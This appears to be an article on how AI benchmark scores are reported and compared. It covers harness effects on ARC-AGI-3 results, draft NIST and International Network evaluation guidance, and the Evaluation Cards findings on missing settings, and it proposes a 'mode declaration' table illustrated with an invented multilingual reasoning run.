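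Neither harness holds the budget constant. GPT-6 Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on the games it solved in both harnesses. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, but the listed costs for GPT-6 Astra range from about $17,300 to $49,800, so the cap can't have applied to those runs.

Scores from the two harnesses easily end up side by side. The main results table has one column for ARC-AGI-3, which includes 7.78% for GPT-5.6, from the Standard harness, and 99.95% for GPT-6, from the adapter. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the start of an AGI era on the strength of the 99.9% score, although ARC Prize had published both of Astra's scores on launch day. The apparent gain over GPT-5.6 Sol divides into two parts:

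99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2

The first part is the difference between the models in the Standard harness. The second, about two fifths of the total, comes from changing Astra's harness. Progress between the two models was very large by either measure, but it wasn't 92 points in any single harness.

### What current guidance asks for

Official guidance now covers part of this problem. In January 2026, NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a first draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with comments open until 31 March. The International Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, based its July document on that draft and still linked to the draft version.

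Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's principles for designing a protocol as comparability, closeness to real use, cost control and performance optimisation. The Princeton researchers ask NIST to add reliability. They had studied 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs. They ran each task five times and also varied the prompt wording, data formats and technical conditions.

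A single run of a fixed prompt can't distinguish between two models that each succeed 70% of the time if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks on each run. Testing one wording also can't show whether a model fails when someone phrases the same request differently. The researchers found that such failures were common. They describe their results as preliminary and drawn from a limited set of benchmarks, but repeating runs and rewording prompts is sensible even if the problem is smaller than they think.

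The Network treats comparability in scoring and in generation separately. Evaluators should always judge outputs with the same criteria, rubrics and graders. How strictly they should standardise prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. If they want to know what a model can do, a score from a prompt that works badly for that model is poor evidence.

Requiring an identical scoring rule is better than requiring identical prompts, but the same rule can still treat outputs unequally, for example if it uses only the last line. Comparable scoring therefore requires a rule that extracts every model's answers about equally well, which evaluators can check by hand on a sample from each model.

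The Network also asks evaluators to state their objective, document sampling settings and reasoning effort, and record the model version, provider, prompt templates and scoring configuration. It asks them to keep full logs and validate any model judge against human judgments. It doesn't list the language of reasoning among the settings to record. Its guidance doesn't cover tests of agents that use tools, although the Network says many of the practices apply to those tests.

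Published results fall far short of even these requests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) took 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks from the Every Eval Ever database and checked whether each one reported basic settings such as temperature, token limit, prompt template and reasoning.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Results with at least one of the minimal settings missing | 96.5% |
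| Documentation fields filled in for the median benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Cases with several reporting organisations whose scores differed by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% |

When a developer and an outside party both reported a result, the outside reports included 16.6% of the settings and the developers' reports included none. The developers' scores, which attract the most attention on launch day, are therefore the hardest to compare with other scores.

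The 96.5% figure describes only what reached the database, and some evaluators may have recorded settings that were never entered. That makes little difference to a reader comparing two published scores. The 51.9% figure covers only the small minority of scores reported by more than one organisation, so it may not hold for the rest. It is still strong evidence that the names of the benchmark and the model are not enough to identify a score. Without the settings, nobody can tell how many of these disagreements come from different prompting modes.

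Part of the confusion comes from benchmark names. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. Reuel and colleagues therefore attach every score to a full path, from the benchmark family down to the exact subset and metric. Their format has no such path for the prompting mode, though it flags differences in setup between results.

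### A mode declaration

An evaluator can state the prompting mode in a short declaration published with each score. The example below describes an invented run in which a model solves Thai word problems and reasons in Thai. The last column compares each field with the Network's voluntary guidance.

| Field | Entry | Does the guidance ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Compare models on reasoning in the user's language, with the same prompt and token limit for all | Yes |
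| Model | Exact version, run on the evaluator's own servers in November 2026 | Yes |
| Items | The 250 Thai problems in MGSM, four attempts each | Yes |
| Answer method | The model replies freely after reasoning and puts the number in a box; the evaluator writes none of the reply | Partly: the prompt template |
| Reasoning type | Built-in, at high effort | Partly: the effort level |
| Token budget | 32,000 for trace and answer together; 2.1% of outputs reached it and count as wrong | Partly: the limit, as a setting |
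| Sampling | Temperature 0.6 | Yes |
| Input language | Thai | No |
| Instruction language | English | No, but the template shows it |
| Reasoning language | Thai requested | No, but the template shows it |
| Output language | Thai, with the answer in digits from 0 to 9 | No |
| Tools | None; no search and no code | Partly: logs of anything the model interacts with |
| Scorer | Exact match with the number in the box, checked by hand on 100 outputs | Yes |
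| Observed compliance | 87% of traces in Thai, 11% in English and 2% mixed, with the detector and its threshold named | No |
| Score | 71.4% over all runs; 63.0% if traces not in Thai count as wrong | Yes, with a measure of uncertainty |

Most of the missing fields concern language and what the model did, rather than what the evaluator asked for. Without the compliance field, a reader would take 71.4% as a score for reasoning in Thai, although 13% of the traces were in English or mixed. A search-enabled score would also need the full search setup under tools and a count of the runs that retrieved the benchmark's own answers.

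A reader can compare two declarations field by field. Suppose another evaluator reports 76% for a second model on the same problems, with English reasoning and a limit of 64,000 tokens. The 4.6-point gap could come from the model, the language or the token limit. Rerunning the second model with Thai reasoning and the lower limit would show how the models compare in the declared mode. One more run, with only the language or only the limit changed, would show which of the two had raised the second model's score.
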